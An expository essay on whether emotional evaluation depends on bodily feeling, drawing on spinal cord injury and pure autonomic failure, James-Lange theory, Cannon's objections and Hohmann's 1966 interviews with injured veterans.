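# Spinal Cord Injury, Autonomic Failure and the Role of Feeling in Emotional Evaluation

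## The question, the nerves involved and what each result would show

An emotion usually includes an assessment of something as good or bad for the person who has it. A frightened person takes something to be dangerous, an angry person takes it as a slight, and a grieving person takes it as a loss. Emotions also come with bodily changes, such as a pounding heart, sweating palms or a churning stomach. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1880s over how the assessment and the bodily changes are related, and in particular whether a person has to feel the changes to make the assessment.

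Some people have lost much of that feeling through accident or illness. A spinal cord injury can block nerve signals between the brain and most of the body. Pure autonomic failure (PAF), a rare degenerative disease, spares ordinary touch and movement but stops the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands from responding normally. If emotional evaluation depends on bodily feeling, people with these conditions should evaluate things differently from other people.

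### The parts of one episode of fear

Suppose a man turns a corner and meets a large, growling dog. He assesses, quickly and perhaps without noticing, what the dog means for his concerns. This is appraisal, a notion the psychologist Magda Arnold brought into emotion research in 1960. She held that people assess events as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. In fear, they assess the event as bad, not yet present, and hard to avoid.

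The appraisal produces an evaluative content, namely that the dog is dangerous. Philosophers distinguish the dog, the particular object of this man's fear, from danger, the property that fear ascribes to whatever it is about. Because his fear ascribes danger to the dog, it can be mistaken, for example if the dog is old and toothless, but a racing heart by itself is neither correct nor mistaken about anything.

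His heart does race, though, and his skin sweats. These are bodily responses, which can happen without his noticing them. If he does notice them, he also has a bodily feeling. That feeling is only part of what the fear is like for him. The episode is also unpleasant, and the dog itself seems menacing. The philosopher Peter Goldie argued that emotions include "feelings towards" their objects. Someone afraid of slipping on ice, for example, has a feeling directed at the ice, which no bodily sensation could replace. If Goldie is right, a person could lose bodily feeling and keep much of what fear feels like.

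Finally, the man has an urge to get away, which is different from running. The difference matters because many of the people in these studies cannot run.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) makes a similar division, using a hiker who meets a grizzly bear, and describes a long dispute over which parts are essential to emotion. William James gave the most famous answer in 1884, identifying emotion with the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. The philosopher Jesse Prinz's modern version of this view bears more directly on evaluation. Prinz holds that fear is a perception of bodily changes, and that this perception represents danger because its function is to occur in response to danger. Similarly, the needle of a fuel gauge responds to a float but indicates how much fuel is in the tank. On Prinz's view, the perception of the body carries the evaluative content.

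A more modest claim, the peripheral feedback hypothesis, is that signals returning from the body produce or strengthen emotional feeling. Someone can accept this and still deny that evaluation depends on those signals. A patient might report weaker fear than before his injury, yet judge a dog to be just as dangerous and avoid it just as readily. Studies therefore need to measure the strength of a patient's feeling, his evaluation of the threat and his behaviour separately.

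### How signals leave the brain and return

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, blood vessels, glands and gut. Its two main branches leave the central nervous system at different places, which is why a cord injury affects them so unequally.

The sympathetic branch prepares the body for emergencies. Commands from the hypothalamus and brainstem run down the spinal cord to nerve cells in its thoracic (chest) and upper lumbar (lower back) segments, from T1 to L2. Those cells send fibres out of the cord to relay stations called ganglia, and other fibres run from there to the organs. Henke, Billington and Gater (2022), in *Autonomic Dysfunction and Management after Spinal Cord Injury*, assign the heart to segments T1–5, the gut to T6–11, and the bladder and reproductive organs to T10–L2. The nerves to the adrenal medulla, which releases adrenaline into the blood, typically arise from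 T7 and T8.

The parasympathetic branch mostly calms the body, and most of it bypasses the spinal cord. This larger part leaves the brainstem through four cranial nerves, including the facial nerve, which stimulates tears and saliva, and the vagus, which runs through the neck to the heart, lungs and upper gut. A smaller part leaves the bottom of the cord, at sacral segments S2–S4, to supply the bladder, lower bowel and sexual organs.

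When the man sees the dog, his brain reduces the vagal braking of his heart and raises sympathetic outflow. His heart speeds up, his pupils widen and the vessels in his skin narrow. Afferent signals then reach the brain by two main routes. Sensory fibres from the organs, skin and muscles enter the spinal cord segment by segment and connect with pathways that climb to the brain. Other fibres travel up the vagus nerve directly to the nucleus tractus solitarius in the brainstem. From there, signals pass through the thalamus to the insula and other parts of the cortex that register the state of the body.

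### What a cord injury removes and spares

Doctors call a lesion complete when they can detect no sensation or voluntary movement below it. The sympathetic nerve cells below the lesion stay alive but are cut off from the brain. *Consequences of spinal cord injury on the sympathetic nervous system* (2023) contrasts a complete injury above T1, which disconnects the brain from all of the sympathetic cells in the cord, with an injury at T11, which disconnects far fewer.

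| Complete lesion at | What loses its link with the brain | What keeps its link |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical (neck) | All sympathetic outflow; sensation and movement in the trunk, legs and some or all of the arms; the sacral nerves | Face, tears, saliva; the vagus in both directions |
| High thoracic (T1–T6) | Sympathetic supply to the gut, adrenal medulla and legs, and some of the heart's; sensation from the chest or upper abdomen down; the sacral nerves | All of the above, most or all of arm function, and more of the heart's sympathetic supply the lower the lesion |
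| Low thoracic (T7–T12) | Sympathetic supply to the pelvic organs and some of the gut's; the legs; the sacral nerves | Also the heart's sympathetic supply and, with lesions below T8, the adrenal medulla |
| Lumbar | Parts of the legs; the sacral nerves | Also nearly all sympathetic outflow |
| Sacral | Bladder, lower bowel and sexual organs in part; skin around the seat | Also most of the legs and all sympathetic outflow |

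After a cervical lesion, the brain can still raise the heart rate to a limited extent by reducing the vagus nerve's slowing effect on the heart. Henke and his co-authors report that after cervical and high thoracic injuries the heart rate seldom exceeds 120 beats per minute, even at maximal exercise.

The vagus matters just as much for signals travelling from the organs to the brain. *Do the psychological effects of vagus nerve stimulation partially mediate vagal pain modulation?* describes experiments on women with complete cord injuries in whom stimulation of the vagina and cervix still reduced pain. A later brain-imaging study of spinal-injured women found that this stimulation activated the nucleus tractus solitarius, as one would expect if the vagus had carried the signal around the lesion. So the brain can still receive signals from organs in the abdomen even when a person has no feeling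 in the skin there.

An intact vagus nerve evidently does not guarantee normal interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. In *Rebuilding Body–Brain Interaction from the Vagal Network in Spinal Cord Injuries*, De Martino, De Bartolo and colleagues (2021) stress that spinal lesions do not involve the vagal pathway. But they also report dulled abdominal sensation after cord injury and, in people with lesions above T6, difficulty feeling hunger and thirst and reduced awareness of the heartbeat.

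Hormones can also carry signals past the lesion, because blood flows around it in both directions. But some glands release hormones only when they receive a nerve signal through the cord, and adrenaline, the hormone people most associate with fear, comes mainly from one of them. In *Renal and Endocrine Responses to Arm Exercise* (Mukai, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2023), 11 men with complete lesions between C6 and C8 and nine able-bodied men turned a hand crank for 30 minutes at half their maximum oxygen consumption. Aldosterone and antidiuretic hormone, which regulate salt and water, rose in both groups, but adrenaline rose only in the able-bodied men and did not change in the injured men. Similarly, in *Acute Effects of Caffeine on Heart Rate Variability*, caffeine raised adrenaline in able-bodied and paraplegic participants but not in tetraplegic participants, whose injuries are in the neck.

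The release of cortisol, a slower stress hormone, does not depend on the spinal cord. *Absence of detectable melatonin and preservation of cortisol* (2000) followed five people with complete injuries and found robust daily cortisol rhythms in all of them. The three with cervical injuries produced no detectable melatonin. The gland that makes melatonin is inside the skull, but the brain's signal to it travels down through the cord before returning to the head. The study had only five participants and measured daily rhythms rather than reactions to a fright, so it does not show how much cortisol a tetraplegic person releases when frightened.

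Sympathetic cells disconnected from the brain can still fire by reflex. In people injured at T6 or above, a full bladder or an ingrown toenail can set off autonomic dysreflexia, a surge in blood pressure that may come with headache, flushing and sweating above the injury. Henke and colleagues report that 92% of people injured above T6 have such episodes within the first year. These people can therefore have strong bodily arousal, and feel some of it, when nothing frightening is present. Some autonomic fibres may also survive an injury classed as "complete", because that label rests on a clinical examination of touch and movement, which cannot establish that every autonomic fibre has gone. A severed cord has no surviving fibres at the cut, but a bruised one often keeps some intact tissue.

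PAF produces almost the reverse pattern. The peripheral autonomic nerves degenerate, so the loss follows no level of the cord, but sensation from the skin, muscles and joints still reaches the brain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett notes in *Pure Autonomic Failure*, an endnote to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, that these patients have trouble raising their heart rate and blood pressure during exercise or mental arithmetic. A frightened person with PAF can still feel his shoulders tense and his legs start to move, whereas someone with a complete neck injury cannot feel his legs but still has a working vagus nerve. Each condition removes a different part of bodily feeling, and neither removes all of it, so similar results in the two groups would be stronger evidence than results from either alone.

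### Four hypotheses

Bodily feeling could be related to evaluation in at least four ways.

| Hypothesis | Role of bodily feeling | Expected after a large loss of bodily feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Feeling the upheaval is what taking the dog to be dangerous consists in | No emotional evaluation; at most a cool judgement that the dog may bite |
| Causal | Feeling the upheaval brings the evaluation about | The evaluation fails to occur or comes late, unless something else triggers it |
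| Adjusting | The evaluation arises without it; bodily feeling changes its strength or duration | The dog still counts as dangerous, but less so or for a shorter time |
| Irrelevance | None | The same evaluation, equally strong and lasting, even if the fear feels different |

The obvious result to look for is a patient who feels less in his body and evaluates as he always did. It looks like a refutation of the constitutive and causal hypotheses, but whether it is one depends on how much feeling he has lost. A man who goes deaf in one ear can still follow a conversation, and nobody concludes that following a conversation does not require hearing. In the same way, evaluation might need only some minimum of bodily feeling. If the patient's face, throat, breathing and vagus supply more than that minimum, his evaluations should survive on either hypothesis. Nobody knows where the minimum lies.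 What a severe loss can do is narrow the range: the less feeling remains alongside intact evaluation, the smaller the required amount must be. (A stricter version, on which evaluation weakens in proportion to bodily feeling, is easier to test, because even a moderate loss should show.)

Patients may also lose signals from the body without losing as much bodily feeling. Barrett thinks that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, and that patients with these conditions probably have feelings based on predictions that no incoming signal corrects. If so, a lesion could remove most of the signals from the body and still leave more feeling than researchers would expect from the anatomy. Researchers therefore need to ask patients what they feel as well as establish where the lesion is.

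Emotional evaluation and considered judgement can disagree. A visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may judge that it is perfectly safe and still be afraid. A defender of the constitutive hypothesis will therefore say that a patient who calls the dog dangerous has merely judged that it is. A correct answer on a questionnaire does not rule this out. Evidence that the danger also holds the patient's attention, or makes him want to get away, would be a stronger sign that his emotional evaluation is intact.

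The opposite result, weaker emotion after injury, would also be hard to interpret. If patients report only that fear feels fainter, this supports the peripheral feedback hypothesis but does not rule out even irrelevance, since the dog may seem as dangerous as ever. A cord injury also changes a person's work, relationships and exposure to danger, any of which could affect emotion independently of the missing signals. Comparing high lesions with low ones partly controls for this, because both groups live with a serious injury but the high-lesion group has lost more autonomic signalling. Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022), in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, recommend this comparison, between complete, long-standing injuries at or above T6 and lower injuries. But they also link the unstable blood pressure that follows high injuries to poorer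 attention and slower thinking. A patient with a neck injury might respond less to a frightening picture because he feels less in his body, or because too little blood is reaching his brain.

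## 1884 to 1931: James's theory and the first nerve-cutting tests

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the psychologist William James argued that bodily changes such as trembling come before an emotion, not after it as common sense holds. On his account, the sight of a bear directly makes a man tremble, and "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". Without that feeling, the man might see the bear and judge it best to run, but he could not feel afraid.

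James limited the claim to what he called the standard emotions, such as fear, anger, rapture and greed, in which a wave of bodily disturbance accompanies the exciting sight or thought. He set aside quieter pleasures, such as solving a problem. He also assumed that the changes in muscles, glands, blood vessels and organs are numerous enough to give every shade of emotion its own pattern, and that a person feels each change, clearly or dimly, the moment it occurs.

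### Subtracting the body from an emotion

James's main argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong emotion and then remove every feeling of its bodily symptoms. He could not conceive of any fear that would be left without the feelings of a quick heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips, weak limbs, gooseflesh and a stirring in the gut. Rage would be reduced to a calm judgment that somebody deserves punishment, and grief to the recognition that certain circumstances are deplorable.

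These remaining states are evaluations, so James thought that a person could lose all emotional feeling and still judge things to be good or bad. He claimed that the felt character of the standard emotions is bodily feeling. The constitutive hypothesis requires the further claim that a judgment made without feeling is a different kind of evaluation from the one an angry person makes.

The thought experiment is weaker than James took it to be. He admitted that some people's introspection disagreed with his, and he suspected that many of them had misunderstood the question. Even if everyone agreed, people might find it hard to imagine fear without a pounding heart only because the two so regularly occur together. And someone who pictures a man with limp muscles, calm breathing and a placid face may be picturing a man who is not angry. In 1895 the philosopher John Dewey argued that James had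 isolated only the "feel" of being angry, which we can separate in thought but never exists by itself.

The Danish physician Carl Lange independently developed nearly the same theory and published it in 1885. *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, by the physiologist Walter Cannon (1927), distinguished the two versions. Lange traced all emotion to the vasomotor centre, which controls the width of the blood vessels, and cited the effects of wine, opium and cold showers on people's moods. James included sensations from the skin, muscles and organs, though he thought the organs probably contributed most. Lange's version therefore implied that cutting the brain off from the circulation and the organs would eliminate emotion, while James's implied that it would eliminate most of it.

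### The patient James asked for

James proposed testing his theory on a patient with no sensation inside or outside the body but with normal movement and intelligence. If such a patient were emotionally apathetic, that would be strong evidence for the theory, but if strong emotional feeling persisted, that would "completely overthrow" it.

The closest case James knew of came from the German physician Adolf Strümpell. The patient, a shoemaker's apprentice of 15, had no sensation except through one eye and one ear. Yet he had shown shame when he soiled his bed, and grief when he saw a favourite dish and thought he could no longer taste it. James wrote to ask whether the boy had really felt these emotions or had only displayed them. Strümpell replied that he had not examined him with that question in mind, but he remembered the boy getting angry, quarrelling with the hospital attendants and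 fearing punishment. Strümpell did not think the case favoured the theory, but nor did he think it refuted it, because the anaesthesia resembled that of hysterical patients and signals from the body might still have been reaching the brain normally.

James could not see why this last point mattered. It hardly matters for his own theory, since the theory requires a person to feel the bodily changes and the boy apparently felt none. It matters more for the peripheral feedback hypothesis, because signals the boy did not feel could still have strengthened his emotions.

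James replied that the boy also ate and drank, and a stranger would have assumed he was hungry and thirsty until he explained that he felt neither. His shame and anger might likewise have been outward signs without any feeling. James wrote that the next such patient should be asked directly. If the patient recognised the same mood he had known when healthy, that would refute the theory. James found this incredible, because he thought losing the body's contribution must at least diminish the feeling "in some way". But this is a much weaker prediction than no feeling at all, since a patient who reported fainter anger would confirm it while contradicting the stronger one.

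### The theory after 1894

Ten years later James answered his critics in *The Physical Basis of Emotion* (1894), and his answers changed what a test of his theory could refute. W. L. Worcester had pointed out that a chained bear may arouse only curiosity, and that people run from a bear because they suppose it can hurt them. James replied that the trigger is the whole situation, not just the sight of the animal. The same bear can provoke flight or attack, depending on whether the overpowering idea it suggests is of its killing us or of our killing it.

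That reply puts something very like an appraisal before the bodily changes. James also insisted that he had meant to explain only the "emotional seizure", the excitement that grips a person, and that an object could still seem mildly agreeable or disagreeable without it. A patient who lost all bodily sensation could therefore still believe that bears are dangerous and dislike the thought of meeting one without counting against the theory. The patient would count against it only if they still felt the seizure.

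James also regretted having written that we are frightened because we run. He now said that the invisible changes in the organs were far more essential than running. This gave him an answer to a case reported by a Dr Berkley in Baltimore, of a woman who had no sense of pain, temperature or pressure but still showed grief, shame, surprise and fear. Berkley thought her emotions were only a little less vivid than before. James noted that she could still feel when she needed to empty her bladder or bowels, so she kept some sensation from the organs and might well have felt emotion. Defenders of James can likewise argue that most people with spinal cord injuries keep some sensation from the organs, because their vagus nerve is intact.

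James was more impressed by the French physician Paul Sollier, who had set out to test the theory. Sollier's main patient, a man of 44, had lost nearly all sensation and said that he loved nobody and disliked nobody. His apathy had grown along with his numbness. But the man was also half paralysed, so he did not meet James's own condition that the patient move normally. As James acknowledged, damage to the man's nervous system could also have caused the numbness and the apathy separately. The man was not wholly indifferent either, since he often feared that his daughter was dead.

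Sollier also hypnotised two women and suggested to them that parts of their bodies had gone numb. When only the surface of the body was numb, their emotions were almost normal. When only the organs were numb, emotion disappeared almost as completely as when the whole body was. This closely fits James's emphasis on the organs, but a suggestible person who is told she has no feeling inside may also take this as an instruction to feel no emotion. James himself warned that experiments by suggestion are fallible.

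### Dogs, cats and a woman with a broken neck

In experiments published in 1900, the English physiologist Charles Sherrington tested James's theory by cutting the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs. The brain then received no signals from the heart, stomach or other abdominal organs, and almost none from the skin and muscles behind the shoulders. The head and face kept their sensation.

One of the dogs was markedly emotional, and the operation did not visibly change her temperament. She still greeted her attendant with joy and growled at a visitor who had enraged her months earlier. The hair on her back no longer bristled, because the nerves that raise it were no longer connected to the brain. Sherrington also tested her for disgust by putting dog meat in her usual bowl of milk. Although hungry, she sniffed at it, hesitated and turned away. When the attendant brought a fresh bowl with horse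 meat, she ate it.

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan objected that the dogs had formed their emotions with the help of bodily sensations before the operation, and might now be drawing on memories of those sensations. Sherrington answered that he had operated on one dog at nine weeks, too early for a puppy in a kennel to have learned disgust at dog meat. He acknowledged one weakness in his evidence, that signals from the face could still reach the brain. He concluded that sensations from the organs reinforce an emotion but do not start it. This conclusion is close to the adjusting hypothesis and compatible with the modest form of the peripheral feedback hypothesis.

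Cannon and two colleagues later removed the entire sympathetic system from cats and kept them healthy for many months. The cats could no longer narrow their blood vessels when excited, release adrenaline from the adrenal medulla or halt their digestion. When faced with a barking dog, they still hissed, growled, flattened their ears, bared their teeth and raised a paw to strike, but their hair no longer stood on end.

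Sherrington's dogs lost most of the sensation from their bodies, as people with high cord injuries do, and lost the vagus as well. The cats lost many of the bodily responses themselves but kept their spinal cords, their vagus nerves and the sensation in their skin and limbs, which makes them more like people with PAF. Both groups still displayed emotion, so the display does not seem to depend on any part of the body that only one of the operations spared. It may still depend on the face and head, which could send signals to the brain in both groups.

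In 1921 the New York neurologist Charles Dana described a woman of 40 who had fallen from a horse and broken her neck at the third and fourth cervical vertebrae. She lived for almost a year, paralysed and without sensation from the neck down. Dana reported that she showed grief, joy, displeasure and affection and that her personality did not change, and he inferred that emotion is seated in the brain. Her vagus nerve was intact, however, so she had lost less than Sherrington's dogs. Dana also described the emotions she showed, whereas James had asked for a comparison of how emotions felt before and after such a loss of sensation.

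### Cannon's five objections

By 1927 Cannon had assembled the case against James and Lange under five heads.

1. Separating the organs from the brain does not alter emotional behaviour. The dogs and the cats are the evidence.
2. The organs respond in much the same way in fear, rage, fever, cold, suffocation and low blood sugar. If feeling those responses were the emotion, all these states should feel alike.
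3. The organs are relatively insensitive. Surgeons can cut, crush or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort.
4. The organs react too slowly. Smooth muscle takes between a quarter of a second and nearly a second to begin contracting, and some glands take seconds or minutes, yet people often reacted emotionally to pictures within 0.8 seconds.
5. Producing the bodily changes artificially does not produce the emotion. The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón injected people with adrenaline, and they reported palpitations and trembling. Some said that they felt "as if afraid", but they said it calmly. A minority became truly emotional, some of them only because Marañón had first talked to them about their sick children or dead parents.

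Only the first objection concerns cutting the nerves between body and brain. The fifth draws on the reverse experiment, in which bodily changes are induced rather than removed. The second is the most damaging to the idea that people evaluate a situation by feeling their bodily responses. If a man's heart and gut respond alike to a threat and an insult, he cannot tell which one he faces from those feelings alone.

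James's supporters, among them the psychologist James Angell and the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, answered that the muscles distinguish one emotion from another, since people hold their bodies differently in anger and in fear. Cannon countered by citing patients with damage to one side of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Warmth or music could feel intensely pleasant or unpleasant on the affected side of the body, but sensations of posture felt neither pleasant nor unpleasant. This shows only that posture has no pleasant or unpleasant feeling in itself, and it could still help to distinguish emotions.

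The third objection also partly weakens the first. If the organs send the brain so few signals, cutting them off removes little, and unchanged behaviour is unsurprising. This does not save James's theory, which gave the organs the main role, but it does make the operations a poor test of bodily feeling in general. Cannon probably also underestimated how much the organs signal to the brain. He wrote that visceral nerves may have only a tenth as many sensory fibres as outgoing ones, citing a count from nerves that serve the pelvis, but most fibres in the vagus are sensory.

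Cannon proposed instead that emotion depends mainly on the thalamus, a view he defended again in 1931. In his account, when something exciting happens, the thalamus sends signals down to the muscles and organs and up to the cortex at about the same time. The upward signals add emotional quality to plain perception, so the pounding heart accompanies fear but doesn't produce it. A person with a broken neck should therefore feel fear about as strongly as before the injury, rather than much more weakly or not at all, as James's theory implies.

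### Behaviour without feeling

Angell and Perry made the more basic objection that a dog's growl shows it is behaving angrily but leaves open whether it feels anything. James had said the same about Strümpell's apprentice. Sherrington could not believe that an animal that followed a stranger's every movement and growled viciously had a perception that led to such purposeful conduct but produced no angry feeling. Cannon conceded that there was "no real basis for either affirming or denying" felt emotion in the animals, but he maintained that on James's theory they should have lost most of their feeling, and they behaved as angrily and fearfully as ever.

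Some of Cannon's other evidence supports his opponents here. To support the thalamic theory, he described cats that displayed complete fury after surgeons had removed the cortex, patients under ether who sobbed or fought and afterwards remembered nothing, and patients with brain disease who shook with laughter without feeling amused. If people can laugh without feeling amused, a dog can presumably growl without feeling angry.

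This reply raises a problem, however, because Sherrington's dog did more than growl. She distinguished the attendant from the visitor and horse meat from dog meat, and acted accordingly. If she felt nothing, then an animal can sort the things around it into welcome, hostile and disgusting without emotional feeling. If she did feel something, she felt it without most of her body. Either way, much of what evaluation does for an animal survived a very large loss of bodily signals. James could accept this, since his theory allows a cold judgement to survive too. The result is harder to reconcile with the constitutive and causal hypotheses, although the sensation left in the dog's head may have been enough to produce the feeling they require.

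More surgery could not show whether the dog felt her anger, and modern experiments that alter bodily signals in animals have the same limitation. A person who has been angry both before and after an injury can compare the two experiences, and James had wanted doctors to ask their patients for this comparison. When the psychologist George Hohmann asked men with spinal cord injuries for it in the 1960s, some described angry outbursts with so little feeling behind them that he likened the behaviour to acting.

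## 1966: Hohmann's interviews with 25 men with spinal cord injuries

In 1959 a doctoral student, J. W. McKelligott, asked patients with spinal cord injuries whether their emotional feelings had changed since the injury. Few said they had, but McKelligott had the impression that they were holding back. He consulted Ernest Bors, who ran the Spinal Cord Injury Service at the Veterans Administration Hospital in Long Beach, California, and had treated perhaps 2,000 such patients. He also consulted the service's psychologist, George Hohmann, who had worked with hundreds and was himself paraplegic. Both already expected weaker emotion in patients with high lesions. Bors said he had never seen anyone with a complete neck lesion show a "full-blown" response of anger. They agreed that the question needed a more thorough study, and Hohmann carried out the interviews.

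Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, reported on 25 male veterans, five at each of five lesion levels: cervical, high thoracic, low thoracic, lumbar and sacral. (The abstract gives 26, but the text and tables account for 25.) The men were 27 to 47 years old and had lived with their injuries for 2 to 17 years, with a median of 11. Hohmann knew all of them. He chose men who had finished high school, had no special psychiatric problems and had enough sexual experience before their injury to compare with their experience after it. They were therefore unusually able to answer the question James had wanted doctors to ask, but they were not typical patients.

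Hohmann looked for men with clinically complete lesions, but he acknowledged that three of the five cervical lesions could not have been complete. The nerve that drives the diaphragm leaves the cord between the third and fifth cervical segments, so a complete lesion that high would have suffocated these men at the time of injury. Three men in the group that should have lost the most feeling therefore kept some connections between brain and body, though how many is unknown. One of them, C.N., supplied several of the study's best-known quotations.

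### The interview and the scoring

Hohmann asked each man to recall a particularly notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from after it, and to say how the feelings differed. He did this for sexual excitement, fear, anger and grief, then asked for an overall comparison. He directed the men's attention to their feelings "rather than toward the concomitant ideation", meaning the thoughts that came with them.

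He also asked whether any other feelings had changed. Almost every man in the early interviews mentioned crying more easily, or getting a lump in the throat, at farewells, in church or during a touching film. This matched Hohmann's own experience since his injury, so he added it to the interview under the name "sentimentality".

Hohmann scored the answers with symbols. He gave "about the same" a zero, a plain report of less feeling one minus sign ("decreased"), and an emphatic or colourful report, such as "a helluva lot less", two ("greatly decreased"). One or two crosses marked increases in the same way. A plain-spoken man could therefore be recorded as having lost less feeling than a more colourful speaker who had lost the same amount. Hohmann mentions no second scorer and no attempt to hide the men's lesion levels from the scorer.

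### The results

| Feeling | Weaker (greatly weaker) | Unchanged | Stronger (greatly stronger) | Could not compare | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 (10) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22.04 |
| Fear | 18 (8) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9.33 |
| Anger | 20 (6) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 13.14 |
| Grief | 5 (0) | 5 | 4 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 (8) | 0 | 21.04 |
| Overall estimate | 21 (6) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12.04 |

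The test values measure how lopsided the changes were. Suppose that spinal injury had no consistent effect on fear, so that a man who noticed a change was as likely to report more fear as less. Twenty-one men noticed a change, and about half should then have gone each way. In fact 18 reported less fear and 3 reported more. The test takes the difference between these counts, subtracts one because counts come only in whole numbers, squares the result and divides by the number of changes:

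(|18 − 3| − 1)² / 21 = 196 / 21 = 9.33

Chance alone would give a value above 6.63 one time in a hundred. The same formula reproduces all six values in the table. The formula leaves out the four men whose fear had not changed and counts "greatly weaker" the same as "weaker".

A large value means that decreases outnumbered increases by more than chance would explain, but it does not identify the cause. Most of these men were in their twenties when they were injured and in their thirties or forties when Hohmann interviewed them, and people may become calmer over those years. Three of the men with high thoracic lesions said they had become more mature and better at controlling their anger. Since Hohmann did not interview uninjured men of the same age, he could not measure how much ageing contributed.

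The comparison between lesion levels is more useful here, because all the men had grown older and all had lived through a serious injury.

| Lesion level (five men each) | Sexual excitement | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical | 5 weaker (4 greatly) | 5 weaker (4 greatly) | 5 weaker (2 greatly) |
| High thoracic | 5 weaker (4 greatly) | 5 weaker (3 greatly) | 5 weaker (1 greatly) |
| Low thoracic | 5 weaker (1 greatly) | 4 weaker (1 greatly), 1 unchanged | 4 weaker (2 greatly), 1 unchanged |
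| Lumbar | 5 weaker (1 greatly) | 4 weaker, 1 unchanged | 3 weaker (1 greatly), 1 unchanged, 1 stronger |
| Sacral | 4 weaker, 1 unchanged | 2 unchanged, 3 stronger | 3 weaker, 1 unchanged, 1 stronger |

For fear and sexual excitement, the largest drop in "greatly weaker" answers comes between the high and low thoracic groups. Injuries below roughly this point spare the brain's sympathetic control of the heart, so the pattern fits Hohmann's conclusion that sympathetic responses, and the signals returning from them, are important components of emotional feeling. Ageing is a poor explanation because the men with cervical lesions reported the greatest losses but had been injured for only six years on average, compared with ten to twelve in the other groups, so age had had less time to weaken their emotions since the injury.

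The pattern is uncertain because each group had only five men, and Hohmann described it as a trend without testing it statistically. It is weak for anger, since as many men with low thoracic lesions as with cervical ones reported a great decrease. In the sacral group, all three men whose fear had increased described incidents related to falling. Two walked on crutches and the third had an artificial leg, so falling had become more dangerous for them, which could explain their greater fear regardless of the signals their brains received.

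The lumbar results also fit poorly with Hohmann's explanation. These men kept nearly all of their sympathetic outflow, yet four of the five counted as having less fear. They told him that the fear was probably as intense as before but did not last as long. One of them, H.G., had a tyre blow out while he was driving fast on a mountain road. He was very scared, but the fear ended as soon as he knew he was safe, whereas before his injury he would have needed two or three hours to calm down. If these four men count as unchanged in intensity, 14 decreases remain against 3 increases, and the test value falls from 9.33 to 5.88. A value that large would still occur by chance less than one time in twenty, but it is considerably weaker evidence.

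The men's reports of sexual excitement were the most uniform but are the hardest to interpret. A cord injury can directly remove sensation from the genitals and make sex difficult or impossible. Only 14 of the 25 men had completed intercourse since their injury. The loss of excitement may therefore not come from missing feedback from a racing heart or flushed skin. B.M., who had a sacral lesion, still felt heated, with a pounding heart, and compared his situation to sitting hungry before a good steak that he could not eat.

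Sentimentality increased instead, which is some evidence that the men were not just describing a duller life. Tears and a lump in the throat arise in parts of the body that keep their nerve supply after a cord injury. Hohmann considered whether low sympathetic activity might cause the increase. In that case, men with higher lesions should have become more sentimental than those with lower ones, but only one of the cervical group reported a great increase, against three with high thoracic lesions, two each with low thoracic and lumbar lesions, and none with sacral lesions. He thought that the men might have a mild, chronic depression, or that adjusting to disability might have made them more alert to tender feelings, but he could not say which.

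### What the men still took to be dangerous or unjust

C.N. was alone in bed one day when he dropped a lit cigarette where he could not reach it. After a struggle, he put it out. He told Hohmann that he could have burned to death but that, oddly, he "just didn't feel afraid at all". He plainly knew the cigarette was dangerous, and he did what a frightened man would have done.

It is harder to say whether he evaluated it emotionally. James would have called what remained a cold judgement, and the story is compatible with that, since a man can put out a cigarette because he has worked out that it will burn him. But C.N. also said that he sat around building things up in his mind and worried a lot, although it was "not much but the power of thought". Recurring worry is more than a calm judgement that something may go wrong. It suggests that possible harms still held his attention, even though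 he felt less than he used to when he thought about them.

J.W., whose lesion was in the upper chest, was some way from shore in a fishing boat when a storm blew up and a log punctured the hull. He knew he was sinking and said he was "afraid all right", but he did not feel the trapped panic he once would have. Unlike C.N., he called what he felt fear. He noticed that one part of the feeling was missing because he remembered what being trapped used to feel like. W.E. used the word "afraid" more loosely. He would say he was afraid before a hard exam, but he did not think he really felt it, because he was no longer tense and shaky with a hollow stomach.

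The men described anger in much the same way. C.N. got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". A.J., with a lesion low in the neck, sometimes yelled and cursed when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him. He called it "a mental kind of anger", without the heat it used to have. Only the heat had clearly gone, since he still saw the injustice and objected to it. But he shouted partly to protect himself, so the shouting is poor evidence of how strongly he cared.

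Hohmann described A.J.'s loss as comparable to that of Sherrington's dogs, and argued that the dogs had also been acting when they growled, without feeling angry. The comparison is weak because Sherrington had cut the dogs' vagus nerves as well as their spinal cords, while A.J.'s vagus was intact. Also, A.J. could explain how looking angry helped him, but nobody has such an explanation for a dog that growls at one visitor and greets her attendant with joy. A.J.'s case does show that angry behaviour can continue after much of the feeling that once went with it is gone. Hohmann suspected the same of other paraplegic patients, whom people often thought aggressive because they swore and threw their urinals around.

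A few remarks suggest that evaluation itself may have changed. R.P., another man with a high thoracic lesion, used to lose his temper and get into fights. He reported that far fewer things upset him now, and that the upset passed quickly. If fewer things strike him as offensive, then his evaluations have changed as well as the strength of his feelings. The causal hypothesis would predict that change, and the shorter upsets fit the adjusting hypothesis. But R.P. had been in his early forties when he was hurt and now depended on a wheelchair, and either fact might make a man slower to take offence. Another man in his group said he had become more cautious because he knew he could no longer defend himself.

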